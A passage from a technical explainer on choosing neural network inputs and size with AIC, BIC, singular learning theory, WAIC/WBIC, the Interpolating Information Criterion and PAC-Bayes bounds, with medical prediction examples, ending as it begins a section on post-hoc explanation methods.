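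AIC's penalty is too small when there are few cases for each parameter. For a linear regression with normal noise, the exact optimism is kn/(n − k − 1), counting the noise variance as a parameter. With 500 cases, this is 10.2 for 10 parameters and 215 for 150 parameters, while AIC subtracts 10 and 150. The penalty can also be inaccurate when the model is wrong. Kitagawa fitted a normal distribution to data from a distribution with heavier tails. The optimism was about 3.5, but AIC subtracts only 2, because the normal distribution has two parameters.

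### Where BIC's penalty comes from

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over its parameter values and weighted by a prior. A larger model can reach a higher peak likelihood, but its average also includes many parameter values that fit badly.

The Laplace approximation treats the likelihood as a bell curve around its peak. In the blood-value example, suppose the prior on μ is uniform over a wide range of width W. The average likelihood is then the peak multiplied by √(2π/n)/W, and its logarithm is ℓ − ½ ln n plus a constant that doesn't depend on n. With k parameters, the bell curve narrows in k directions as data accumulate, so ½ ln n is subtracted for each parameter. BIC leaves out the constant and multiplies the rest by −2.

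Schwarz proved that the part BIC omits stays bounded as the number of cases n grows, for a broad range of priors. The proof assumes independent cases and a class of models that does not include neural networks.

The derivations of AIC and BIC both assume that the log-likelihood is smooth and curves downwards in every direction from the best parameters, so that its matrix of second derivatives has an inverse. They also assume that there are enough cases for the fitted parameters to lie close to the ideal ones.

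### Good predictions or the true model

AIC is designed to select models that predict well, whereas BIC's advantage is consistency. *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models* (2011) calls a model true if it contains the distribution that generated the data, and a criterion consistent if it selects the smallest true model once the sample is large enough. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) notes that BIC can do this only if a true model is among the candidates.

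A useless parameter always improves the training fit a little by chance. In a regression, this improvement exceeds AIC's penalty about 16% of the time, however many cases there are, so AIC is not consistent. With 500 cases, the improvement exceeds BIC's penalty 1.3% of the time, and less often with more data. If a statistician tests ten unrelated useless inputs on 500 cases, the chance of keeping at least one is 82% with AIC and 12% with BIC.

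*Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) shows that, in factor analysis, a whole family of penalties gives consistent selection, not just BIC's, as long as the penalties grow with n at a suitable rate. *lassopack* (2019) cites a proof by Yang that a consistent criterion cannot also match AIC's long-run efficiency in prediction. A builder therefore has to decide what the model is for before choosing a criterion. People who build regressions face the same choice, and doctors do not usually reject regressions because of it.

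### McInerney and Burke's procedure

Statisticians can apply AIC and BIC to a neural network too, because training it on squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation with normal noise. *Statistical methods for modelling neural networks* describes using selection criteria and statistical tests to choose the inputs and hidden units of forecasting networks. McInerney and Burke (2024) test the idea most thoroughly in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection*.

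They use networks with one hidden layer. With p inputs and q hidden units, such a network has K = (p + 2)q + 1 weights, and the noise variance is one more parameter. Apart from a constant, the score is

BIC = n ln(mean squared training error) + (K + 1) ln n

Trying every combination of inputs with every number of hidden units would take too long, so they search in stages:

1. They give the network all the inputs and fit versions with 1 to 10 hidden units. They keep the size with the lowest BIC.
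2. They refit the network without each input in turn, and drop the input whose removal lowers BIC most. They repeat this until no removal lowers it.
3. They fine-tune the result by trying one hidden unit more or fewer, then adding or dropping one input. They alternate between the two until a step brings no improvement.

Training can get stuck at weights that are only locally optimal, so each candidate network is fitted several times from different random starting weights, and the fit with the highest likelihood is kept.

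### How often the search finds the true network

McInerney and Burke tested the procedure on artificial data, with outcomes generated by a known network with three inputs and three hidden units. They added ten irrelevant inputs. They ran the search 1,000 times at each sample size with BIC, then repeated this with AIC and with a method closer to common practice, which picked the network with the lowest error on extra validation data, a fifth the size of the training set.

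| Training cases | Criterion | Runs that found the true network | Median number of weights (true: 16) | Median test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | BIC | 43% | 16 | 0.86 |
| 250 | AIC | 0% | 144 | 2.29 |
| 250 | Validation error | 1% | 27 | 1.30 |
| 500 | BIC | 85% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 500 | AIC | 0% | 144 | 1.03 |
| 500 | Validation error | 0% | 37 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | BIC | 99% | 16 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | AIC | 0% | 141 | 0.76 |
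| 1,000 | Validation error | 0% | 34 | 0.57 |

The size of the penalties explains much of the gap between BIC and AIC. The full network, with 13 inputs and 10 hidden units, has 151 weights, and the true network has 16. With 500 cases, and counting the variance as a parameter, their penalties are about 945 and 106 under BIC, and 304 and 34 under AIC. To score better than the true network, the full network would need a training error 81% lower under BIC, but only 42% lower under AIC. A flexible network can come much closer to a 42% reduction just by fitting noise.

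Validation error failed for another reason, which was that the validation set had only 100 cases when there were 500 training cases. An irrelevant input with small weights hardly changes the error on 100 cases, so whether the search removes it depends largely on chance. On average, the search using validation error removed 46% of the irrelevant inputs, compared with 96% for BIC.

The networks selected using AIC predicted nearly as well as those selected using BIC when there were 500 cases or more. BIC's main advantage was that users had to collect and think about only three inputs instead of about eight. That matters in medicine, where an input may be an expensive test or a misleading clue, like asthma in the pneumonia data.

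Premise 4 is therefore false for small networks. Modelers can use a standard criterion to choose both the inputs and the number of hidden units, and with enough data the choice is usually correct.

### Limits of the test

The search's success depends on the number of random starts and the order of selection, which BIC doesn't determine. With 500 cases and five random starts per candidate, the search found the true network in 85% of runs. With one start it did so in 12%, and with ten in 93%. Selecting inputs before hidden units reduced the figure from 85% to 43%, because the search selects inputs more accurately when the hidden layer is about the right size.

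McInerney and Burke also tested the search on data generated by a polynomial instead of a small network. The outcome was x₁ − 0.75x₂² + 0.9x₃x₄x₅ plus noise, and five other inputs were irrelevant. The search found exactly the five relevant inputs in 2% of runs with 250 cases, 50% with 500 and 93% with 1,000. With 250 cases it typically missed about half of the relevant inputs, so a small study could wrongly conclude that a risk factor doesn't matter.

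A regression that could use every product of up to three inputs was worse than the network at picking inputs. It found the right set in 23% of runs with 1,000 cases, although its test error was slightly lower (0.28 against 0.30). Regressions without the three-way products predicted much worse. The network had an advantage here because nobody had to guess in advance which interactions to include.

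All these networks had a single hidden layer, which is a common design. McInerney and Burke (2023), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, cite a review of 430 analyses that compared networks with more traditional regression. Of the studies that reported depth, 70% used one hidden layer. But the results provide little evidence about much deeper and larger networks, such as those that read chest X-rays.

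The number of candidate inputs was also small. *The Pivotal Information Criterion* (2026) points out that BIC's penalty does not account for how many models are being compared. Thirteen inputs allow 8,191 selections, and a study of thousands of blood markers allows vastly more, so some useless selection is likely to look good by luck. Statisticians have proposed an extended BIC that adds a penalty to address this.

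### Change in BIC as a measure of relevance

BIC can also show how much a chosen network relies on each input. McInerney and Burke remove one input, refit the network with the same number of hidden units, and record how much BIC rises.

They applied this to 625 Airbnb listings near Dublin to predict the price from nine inputs. The search selected three inputs and two hidden units. The resulting network had 11 weights and a test error of 0.25, compared with 0.48 for a network with all nine inputs, ten hidden units and 111 weights. Removing the number of guests raised BIC by 200, compared with 90 for the number of reviews per month and 64 for whether the listing was a private room.

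These values are large. Where BIC's approximation holds, a difference of 10 means the data support one model about 150 times as strongly as the other. The measure can also detect effects that an average would hide. Listings with many reviews had almost the same average predicted price as listings with few, yet the network clearly needed this input, presumably because its effect was nonlinear.

Unlike SHAP, the change in BIC describes an input's value across the whole dataset, so it cannot explain a single prediction. It also doesn't show whether an input is safe to use. For example, BIC could have supported keeping asthma in the pneumonia models.

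The Airbnb example is also relevant to the complaint that two competent teams can build different networks from the same data. McInerney and Burke fitted every combination of inputs and hidden units and found two networks, with four and five inputs, whose BICs were slightly lower than that of their own network, by 4.4 and 2.7. Two teams could still end up with different networks, but they would have an agreed way to compare them. In this example, the networks predicted about equally well.

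### Effective parameters and the Network Information Criterion

Counting every weight as a full parameter can give absurd results. Wu and colleagues' eye-disease network had 351 weights and 500 training infants, so its penalty is 702 under AIC and about 2,181 under BIC. A model with no parameters that gave every infant a 50% risk would score 693. The network would therefore score worse than that model under both criteria, even if it fitted every training infant perfectly. Yet the networks in that study ranked new infants fairly well. A network may not use all its weights freely, for example because its builder stopped training early, and the count then exaggerates its complexity.

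Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994) proposed an alternative in *Network Information Criterion*. They extended AIC to networks that cannot reproduce the truth exactly, and to other measures of error, including ones with a penalty on large weights:

NIC = average training loss + tr(GQ⁻¹)/n

Q measures how sharply the average loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their best values. G measures how much the slope of the loss varies from one training case to the next. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(GQ⁻¹) is the effective number of parameters, which is G/Q for a single weight. Noise in the data changes the fitted weight more when G is large and less when Q is large.

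If the network can represent the true distribution and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, G equals Q. Every weight then counts as one parameter, and NIC is AIC divided by 2n. A penalty on large weights increases Q but not G. A penalty that doubles the curvature for a weight makes that weight count as half a parameter.

Murata and colleagues warn that NIC and AIC are only suitable for comparing nested models, where the smaller is a special case of the larger. Networks that differ only in their number of hidden units are nested. Random variation in the sample shifts the average training loss by an amount of order 1/√n, about 0.045 with 500 cases, whereas the penalty is only 0.002 per parameter. In nested models, both losses shift together, so the variation largely cancels out when they are compared. *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion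 (NICc)* (2024) adapts NIC to data that come in clusters, such as patients from the same hospital.

McInerney and Burke tried replacing the plain count in BIC with this effective number (the NIC count), and with generalised degrees of freedom, which measure how much each prediction moves when its own training outcome changes. On an easier version of their problem with 500 cases, the plain count led to the true network in 82% of runs, the NIC count in 2% and generalised degrees of freedom in 10%. When a network has superfluous hidden units, both alternatives are lower than the plain count, so they weaken the penalty when it is needed to remove those units. Generalised degrees of freedom also require many refits, and the NIC count cannot be computed when Q has no inverse.

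This is a good reason to prefer the plain count for finding a small true network, but a weaker one for prediction, since the test errors were 0.53, 0.62 and 0.60. The experiment also used the NIC count with BIC's heavier penalty, so it didn't test NIC itself.

Other builders have made different choices. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) selects inputs with a BIC-type score. In one simulation, the score's penalty counts 100 parameters per input, although the paper says the count should strictly be the total number of weights. *An Exponential-Polynomial Divergence-based Robust Information Criterion for Linear Panel Data Models* (2026) ranks networks for predicting machine failures by several criteria and favours those that most often rank near the top. So premise 4 is partly true as a description of practice, even for networks small enough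 for BIC to work well.

### Superfluous hidden units

To select three hidden units, the search must compare the three-unit network with larger ones, in which at least one unit is superfluous. These larger networks violate the theoretical assumptions behind both AIC and BIC.

If a fourth unit's output weight is zero, its 14 incoming weights (one for each of the 13 inputs, plus a constant term) can take any values without changing the predictions. The likelihood is therefore flat in 14 directions instead of falling away like a bell curve, and its matrix of second derivatives has no inverse. The same problem arises if the fourth unit is a copy of the third, because only the sum of their output weights affects the predictions. Statisticians call a model singular if different parameter values can give the same predictions in this way.

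Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Swapping two hidden units, or reversing the signs of a unit's weights and adjusting the constant, also leaves the predictions unchanged. A network with three hidden units has 48 such equivalent versions, but each is a separate peak with its own bell curve, so the penalty per parameter stays the same.

Superfluous units also cause problems in practice. In McInerney and Burke's simulations with three relevant inputs, they could almost always compute a valid table of the weights' uncertainties for networks with two hidden units. With six hidden units, they could do so in only 38% of runs with 500 cases and 34% with 5,000. A small penalty on large weights raised the success rate to about 98%. Even with the penalty, a significance test that should wrongly flag a useless input 5% of the time did so 49% of the time with 500 cases.

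AIC's failure in the earlier simulation may have the same cause. With 500 cases, the search using AIC ended with an average of 11.4 hidden units, more than the ten it began with. For a network with all 13 inputs to have a better AIC with ten hidden units than with three, its training error must be at least 34% lower. In an ordinary regression with the same numbers of parameters, fitting noise would lower the error by about 23%. Unneeded hidden units therefore probably fit noise better than AIC's derivation assumes, although some of the smaller networks may also have got stuck at poor weights.

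BIC's success does have some theoretical support. The classical justification fails when a network has too many hidden units, but *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (2008) proves that suitable criteria like BIC can still find the right number, because the improvement in fit from superfluous units stays bounded as data accumulate and a growing penalty eventually outweighs it. *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models* (2010) states a similar result for any penalty that grows without limit but more slowly than n, if the builder sets a maximum number of hidden units and some technical assumptions hold. Because so many penalties qualify, the theorem does not establish that the penalty for a superfluous weight should be half of ln n.

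## Selection criteria for large networks

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) often found the right small network in McInerney and Burke's tests, even though its derivation does not hold for networks with superfluous hidden units. It is much less useful for the networks that analyze chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues' network had more than 40 weights for every X-ray in their collection. A network of that size may fit its training data exactly, and BIC cannot rank two networks that both do so.

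### Why AIC and BIC break down

The simplest model with the underlying problem is y = abx + noise, a linear network with one hidden unit. The weight a multiplies the input x, and b multiplies the hidden unit's output. Only their product affects the predictions, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same predictions as a = 1 and b = 6.

The derivations of AIC and BIC require the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes as the weights change. For a network that predicts y as abx, with weights a and b, this matrix has the rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²) if the noise has a variance of 1 and x² averages 1. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 for all weights, so it never has an inverse.

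A network with fewer training cases than weights has additional flat directions. If it has one output and n training cases, small changes in its weights can move the training predictions in at most n independent ways. A network the size of Zech and colleagues' therefore has more than six million directions in which a tiny step has practically no effect on those predictions.

The training fit also stops being informative. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that large networks can reach zero training error even when the labels are noise. A network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to match any outcomes for n cases with d inputs, or 1,012 weights for 500 infants and 12 inputs. With squared error, BIC includes the logarithm of the training error, which is minus infinity for an exact fit, so every network that fits exactly gets the same score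 regardless of its size.

### Watanabe's penalty

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the parameter count with a measure of how common good weights are. Suppose someone draws weights at random from the prior. As ε shrinks, the chance that these weights come within ε of the best possible average log-likelihood behaves like

c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

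where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. In a singular model, λ is often smaller, which means that good weights are more plentiful than the parameter count suggests.

Watanabe proved that the log marginal likelihood then carries the penalty

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

in place of (d/2) ln n, apart from a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. BIC as defined in the previous section is on twice this scale.

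Suppose x has no effect on y in the two-weight model, so the true value of ab is zero. The best weights then form a cross, because ab is zero whenever a or b is zero. If a and b are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, ab lies within 0.01 of zero 5.6% of the time. In a regression with two uncorrelated inputs, both coefficients would have to be close to zero, and random values would fit equally well only 0.008% of the time. The two-weight model has a learning coefficient of 1/2, compared with 1 for the regression, and its multiplicity is 2 because the two lines of best weights cross.

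With 1,000 cases, ln n is 6.91, so the penalty is 0.5 × 6.91 − ln 6.91 = 3.45 − 1.93 = 1.52. Counting parameters would give a penalty of 6.91. The bounded remainder also matters at this sample size. If the estimated effect in the sample is exactly zero, calculating the marginal likelihood directly gives a penalty of 1.82 rather than 1.52.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, found the same pattern in simulated samples of only 50 to 100 cases. They used a mixture of two bell curves whose three parameters are the two means and the share of cases in the first group. When the data came from two groups, twice the log marginal likelihood, measured against the true distribution, fell by 2.98 for each unit of ln n, close to the 3 used in BIC. When all the data came from one bell curve, it fell by only 1.62, close to the theoretical value of 1.5. BIC's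 heavier penalty makes a statistician less likely to report a nonexistent group but more likely to miss a small real one.

If a model averages its predictions over the posterior, the learning coefficient λ also determines how well it predicts. Its expected log-likelihood per new case is about λ/n lower than that of the true distribution. Ordinary training instead settles on a single set of weights, and Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which set.

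### sBIC and the problem of the unknown truth

If the true effect in the two-weight model were 0.5, the best weights would form curves that do not cross, so the multiplicity would be 1 and the penalty 3.45. A statistician therefore has to know whether the effect is zero before calculating the penalty, although the penalty is supposed to help decide that. Estimating the effect first does not help, because an estimate from noisy data is almost never exactly zero, so the penalty would nearly always be 3.45.

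Drton and Plummer's solution is the singular BIC, or sBIC. A statistician calculates an approximate marginal likelihood for each possible truth among the candidate models, then averages these approximations with weights that depend on the data. sBIC is consistent, like BIC, and is the same as BIC for regular models. Drton and Plummer acknowledge that ordinary BIC remains a state-of-the-art method for many singular models.

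sBIC is hard to use on networks because it requires the learning coefficient for every combination of model and possible truth. Mathematicians have worked out exact values for particular families, including mixtures, factor analysis and deep networks without nonlinear units. In August 2026, a general method still covered only two parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that computes the coefficient at a given point for any polynomial in two variables.

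### WAIC and WBIC

Two other criteria make it unnecessary to know the learning coefficient. Both require a sample of networks from a posterior distribution.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), like AIC, estimates the loss on new cases. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) gives the formula. For each training case, the builder takes the loss of the networks' average prediction and adds the variance of the log-probabilities that the individual networks gave to the outcome. WAIC is the average of these sums. Suppose half the networks gave a patient's actual outcome a probability of 80% and the other half gave it 40%. The average is 60%, so the loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The variance of the log-probabilities is 0.12, so this patient's sum is 0.63.

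The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, WBIC, estimates the negative log marginal likelihood. It uses a tempered posterior, which gives the data less influence by multiplying the log-likelihood by a number β below 1. Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, gives a short derivation:

1. Apart from the best achievable fit, the marginal likelihood of the tempered model shrinks roughly like (βn)^−λ.
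2. It follows that the total training loss, averaged over the tempered posterior, exceeds its minimum by about λ/β.
3. If β is 1/ln n, the excess is λ ln n, the main part of Watanabe's penalty.

WBIC is therefore the average total training loss of networks drawn at β = 1/ln n (0.14 for 1,000 cases). In the two-weight example, with an estimated effect of zero, this average is 2.35 above the minimum loss. That is much closer than BIC to the exact penalty of 1.82.

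WAIC and WBIC normally use different values of β, so computing both requires sampling twice. Hayashi and colleagues derive a formula that approximates WAIC from the WBIC sample. But their upper bound on its error grows slowly with the number of cases, while the complexity penalty in n × WAIC stays about the same, so the approximation may be too coarse for comparing similar models.

Sampling is the main obstacle in large networks. Ohzeki points out that the derivation assumes the sampler has reached the tempered posterior, which rarely happens with a limited computing budget. Ohzeki's alternative applies the same reasoning to whatever distribution of weights a training procedure produces in a fixed time. This would let builders compare pairs of networks and training procedures, but it requires an extra assumption about that distribution, and the paper contains no experiments.

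### Estimating the local learning coefficient

For a large network, researchers usually estimate a local version of the learning coefficient, which describes only the weights near those that training found. The procedure resembles WBIC:

1. The researcher starts from the trained weights.
2. Training continues on small batches of data, with random noise added at every step and a pull that keeps the weights near their starting point.
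3. The researcher averages the training loss over these steps and subtracts the loss at the trained weights.
4. Multiplying the difference by n / ln n gives the estimate.

Suppose a network has 10,000 training cases, and its average loss rises from 0.30 to 0.32 during the noisy steps. The estimate is 0.02 × 10,000 / 9.21 = 21.7. A regular model with about 43 parameters would have the same value, though the network might have millions of parameters.

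Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used their exact algorithm to check sampling estimates of the coefficient on networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer. In one design, the exact coefficient fell from 0.75 with one layer to 0.024 with five, so the deepest network was the simplest by this measure. The sampling estimate was 9.7% too low with one layer and 75.2% too low with five. On the three largest networks, sampling failed numerically and the exact algorithm had not finished after an hour. They used the same sampler settings throughout, and better settings might have reduced the errors. But the errors are worrying for larger networks, which usually have no known exact value to tune the sampler against.

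Researchers currently use these estimates mainly to study how networks learn. According to Levine, the estimated coefficient jumps at certain moments in training, apparently when a new internal structure forms, though most of this work is on fairly small networks. Related estimators have identified tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a language model with a billion parameters. This shows that the methods can run at scale, but not that they pick the network that will predict best.

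A low coefficient does not rule out a shortcut either. Suppose one set of weights detects pneumonia, another identifies the hospital, and both fit the training X-rays equally well. With enough data, a Bayesian posterior favours the set with the lower coefficient. Levine notes that the theory does not guarantee that this is the intended solution.

### The Interpolating Information Criterion

The theory behind WAIC and WBIC applies to a network of fixed size as the number of cases grows. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, instead study networks that have more weights than training outcomes and fit every outcome exactly. Their criterion, the IIC, ranks these networks by an approximation to the marginal likelihood.

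The derivation relies on an idea called Bayesian duality. The training data constrain the weights only through the network's predictions for the training cases, so one can group all the weight settings that give the same predictions and add up their prior probability. The result is a prior over n predictions instead of millions of weights, and the marginal likelihood is the same under both. For a network that fits exactly, the marginal likelihood is the density that this new prior gives to the actual outcomes, which measures how plausible those outcomes were before training.

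In linear regression, with the squared coefficients as the penalty, the criterion is

IIC = 2 ln‖θ‖ + (1/n) ln det(XXᵀ) − ln n

Here X is the table of inputs, with one row per case. The vector θ is the exact fit with the smallest norm ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. Lower scores are better.

A case with two patients shows how the first two terms trade off. Each patient's row of inputs has length 1. The two rows are similar in model A (inner product 0.8) and unrelated in model B (inner product 0). If both patients have the outcome 1, model A scores −1.10 and model B scores 0. Model A can fit both outcomes with small coefficients because the rows are similar. If the outcomes are 1 and −1, model A needs large coefficients to separate the patients and scores +1.10, while model B still scores 0.

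For a general network, the IIC has four terms:

- A prior term, which rises as the trained weights become less probable under the prior. It is the logarithm of the log-ratio between the prior's highest density and its density at the trained weights.
- A sharpness term, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the training predictions.
- A curvature term, which compares how steeply the prior falls off among the exact fits with how steeply it falls off around its own peak. This is zero in the linear case above.
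- A correction of −ln N, where N is the number of cases multiplied by the number of outputs.

Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the linear formula on samples of 1,000 handwritten digits, using fixed random transformations of the images as inputs. Both the IIC and the test error fell as they added inputs well beyond the number needed for an exact fit. BIC's penalty would have grown with every added input.

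The IIC does not cover classifiers trained on cross-entropy, which include most diagnostic networks. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so a classifier is considered to fit its data when it gives the right answer the highest probability. That condition is an inequality, but the IIC's derivation requires an exact match. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest training on the Brier score instead, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

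Another problem is the prior, which in an ordinary network has to represent everything that steers training towards one exact fit instead of another, including the optimiser and the starting weights. A companion paper, *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023), leaves the form of this prior to future research. Until someone works it out, a builder has to guess the first and third terms. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the sharpness term needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training outcome. That means 250,000 entries for 500 infants and about 25 billion for 158,323 X-rays.

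### Extending the IIC to other penalties

Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, derive the IIC for linear models that penalise other powers of the coefficients. Adding inputs lowers the norm term and raises the sharpness term when the penalty uses squared coefficients, but lowers both terms when it uses absolute values, which push many coefficients to exactly zero. Hu and Hodgkinson suggest this may be one reason people often prefer the absolute-value penalty to higher powers.

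They tested the criterion on eight datasets, seven of images and one of facial and oral temperatures. In each, they varied the number of random features and compared the IIC with the test error. The rank correlations ranged from 0.785 to 1.000, and only the temperature data gave values below 0.9.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because in models of this kind both the IIC and the test error tend to fall steadily as the number of features grows. Choosing the model with the most features might have done nearly as well. A second test on the temperature data, using polynomial features, is more convincing. Larger models did not keep improving in that test, and the IIC followed the test error instead of continuing to fall steadily.

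The extension has limits even for linear models. The formula works for cubed coefficients only if there are at most three times as many inputs as cases, and the limit is lower for higher powers. Hu and Hodgkinson describe their evidence for the trade-off as initial support, and say that a version for general models would be much more relevant to deep learning.

### When marginal likelihood and test error disagree

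The IIC and WBIC both approximate the marginal likelihood, which is useful for choosing a predictive model only if it ranks models in roughly the same order as test error. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (Chen, Bu and Wornell, 2023) examines this for the Gibbs algorithm, a training method that allows exact formulas. The algorithm draws weights at random, with probability proportional to the prior multiplied by e^(−β × average training loss). If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and β equals n, the number of training examples, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior.

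Their version of AIC adds to the training loss a measure of how strongly the weights depend on the particular training sample, divided by β. This penalty exactly equals the average gap between training loss and test loss. Their version of BIC adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far training moves the distribution of the weights, divided by n. Averaged over the posterior, the total exactly equals the negative log marginal likelihood per case. As the number of cases grows with the model fixed, the two penalties approach the standard p/n and (p/2n) ln n for p parameters.

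Chen and colleagues applied these criteria to simulated data with 200 cases and 400 inputs. They used networks with one hidden layer, fixed its weights at random values and trained only the output weights. The test error peaked at 200 hidden units and then fell below that of the small networks. Their BIC correctly favoured large networks, while classical BIC selected a medium-sized one. But their BIC had no peak, and changing the strength of the prior affected it differently from the test error. The model with the highest marginal likelihood therefore did not always predict best.

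The marginal likelihood includes predictions made with very little data. It equals the probability the model gives to the first case, times the probability it gives to the second after learning from the first, and so on. Test error depends only on predictions made after seeing all the training cases. Suppose a statistician uses a uniform prior to estimate an average blood value from 500 patients. Widening the prior's range from 10 to 10,000 units makes the marginal likelihood 1,000 times smaller but hardly changes the predictions for new patients.

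Chen and colleagues cite Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who observed a similar mismatch outside the Gibbs algorithm, in models trained by ordinary loss minimisation.

### Laplace estimates

Builders can estimate the marginal likelihood of an ordinary trained network with the Laplace approximation, which Immer and colleagues (2021) adapted for choosing between deep networks. If each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/δ, the estimate is

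ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ ℓ − ½δ‖w‖² − ½ Σ ln(1 + hᵢ/δ)

Here w stands for the trained weights and ℓ for the training log-likelihood. Each hᵢ measures how sharply the total training loss curves upwards in one of the perpendicular directions through w. A direction in which hᵢ is 1,000 times δ adds 3.45 to the penalty, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. Extra weights that do not affect the predictions therefore add no penalty, whereas BIC penalises them in full.

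But the Laplace estimate can penalize a model far too little where the model is singular. In the two-weight example with δ = 1 and an estimated effect of zero, the best weights are a = b = 0, where the likelihood is flat in both directions. The Laplace penalty is then zero, while the exact penalty for 1,000 cases is 2.24. Large networks also require a simplified curvature matrix, such as one that ignores interactions between layers, and this simplification makes the estimate less accurate.

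### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") give an upper limit on the test error instead of an estimate. The builder fixes a prior before seeing the data. After training, a common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample,

test error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

In this formula, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and KL is again the divergence of the distribution of trained weights from the prior. Both errors are averages over networks drawn from the distribution of trained weights.

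The PAC-Bayes bound is often loose on small datasets. For a regular model with 16 weights and 500 cases, KL is roughly (16/2) × ln 500 ≈ 50. With a 5% risk that the bound fails, the test error could be up to 24 percentage points above the training error. If the builder sets aside 100 of the 500 cases, a standard guarantee with the same risk puts the true error at most 12 points above the error on those 100. With 50,000 cases, the PAC-Bayes margin is about 3.1 points, compared with 1.7 for a held-out set of 5,000. A better prior or a tighter version of the bound could narrow the PAC-Bayes margin, and researchers have obtained informative bounds for moderately large networks.

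These bounds also help explain why marginal likelihood and test error can disagree. When networks fit the training data exactly, KL equals the negative log marginal likelihood, up to a constant shared by all the models being compared. A high marginal likelihood therefore guarantees a fairly low test error, but a network with a low one may still predict well, because a low value only weakens the guarantee. In the companion paper, Hodgkinson and colleagues use this connection to write a PAC-Bayes bound in terms of the IIC. This bound allows almost any smooth prior, but it holds only in the limit of many cases and an exact fit, so it is not a strict guarantee for a particular dataset.

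### Held-out data as the practical alternative

A hospital's data team could estimate the local learning coefficient or a simplified Laplace marginal likelihood for its network today. The Laplace estimate requires a curvature calculation for each candidate network. Estimating the local learning coefficient requires many extra training steps, and in Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues' experiment, five runs of 10,000 steps took seven to ten minutes even for networks with two weights. WAIC and WBIC are practical for small networks, where the team can check whether the sampler has converged. The IIC is practical for linear models, and sBIC works only for models whose learning coefficients are known.

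None of this evidence gives the team a good reason to replace a held-out set when the goal is prediction. Measuring held-out error takes one run of the network per case and requires no prior, smoothness assumptions or exact fit. Researchers tested the IIC and the Gibbs-based criteria on models in which only the last layer was trained, and even there they judged the criteria by agreement with test error, which a held-out set measures directly. Chen and colleagues note that their version of AIC can be estimated with validation data.

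A score calculated from the training data is more useful when cases are scarce or when the goal is to find out which inputs matter. In McInerney and Burke's small networks, selecting by BIC removed far more of the irrelevant inputs than selecting by validation error did. The experiments with large models did not test the removal of irrelevant inputs.

Premise 4 is therefore nearly true for large networks if a criterion must be a formula applied to the training data. If comparing networks on held-out cases also counts, builders have long had an accepted criterion, but a test set of 91 infants is too small to reliably distinguish networks whose accuracy differs by a few percentage points.

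All these methods assume that future patients come from the same source as the available data, so they don't protect against a shortcut like the one in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks.

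## Explaining a trained network after the fact

Many practitioners keep a network because it predicts better than any readable model they have, or because a supplier sells nothing else. The explainable-AI literature mainly offers them post-hoc explanations. Rule extraction can explain a whole network, but most newer methods explain one prediction at a time, such as a particular patient's 30% risk of dying.

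### Importance measures from the 1990s

In the 1990s, researchers tried to estimate each input's importance from a network's weights. In a network with one hidden layer, every input reaches the output through each hidden unit. *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks* (Mak and Blanning, 1998) describes two measures based on these routes. Yoon and colleagues multiplied the two weights on each route and added the products. With this measure, an input's effects can cancel out if it raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. Garson avoided this problem by using the absolute sizes of the weights, but the resulting measure doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

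Neither measure accounts for how strongly each hidden unit responds to its inputs, which is the factor hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) in the earlier formula for the effect of an input on the log-odds. Mak and Blanning added a third measure that includes the average of this factor over the training cases. They tried all three measures on a network with seven yes/no inputs and three hidden units, which predicted whether 36 MBA students would advise a company to launch a new product. All three ranked the company's position in its industry first. Logistic regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree program ranked expected growth in demand first, and Mak and Blanning could not say for certain why.

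A single ranking also can't show that an input matters for one patient and not for another. Later methods therefore explain individual predictions.

### LIME

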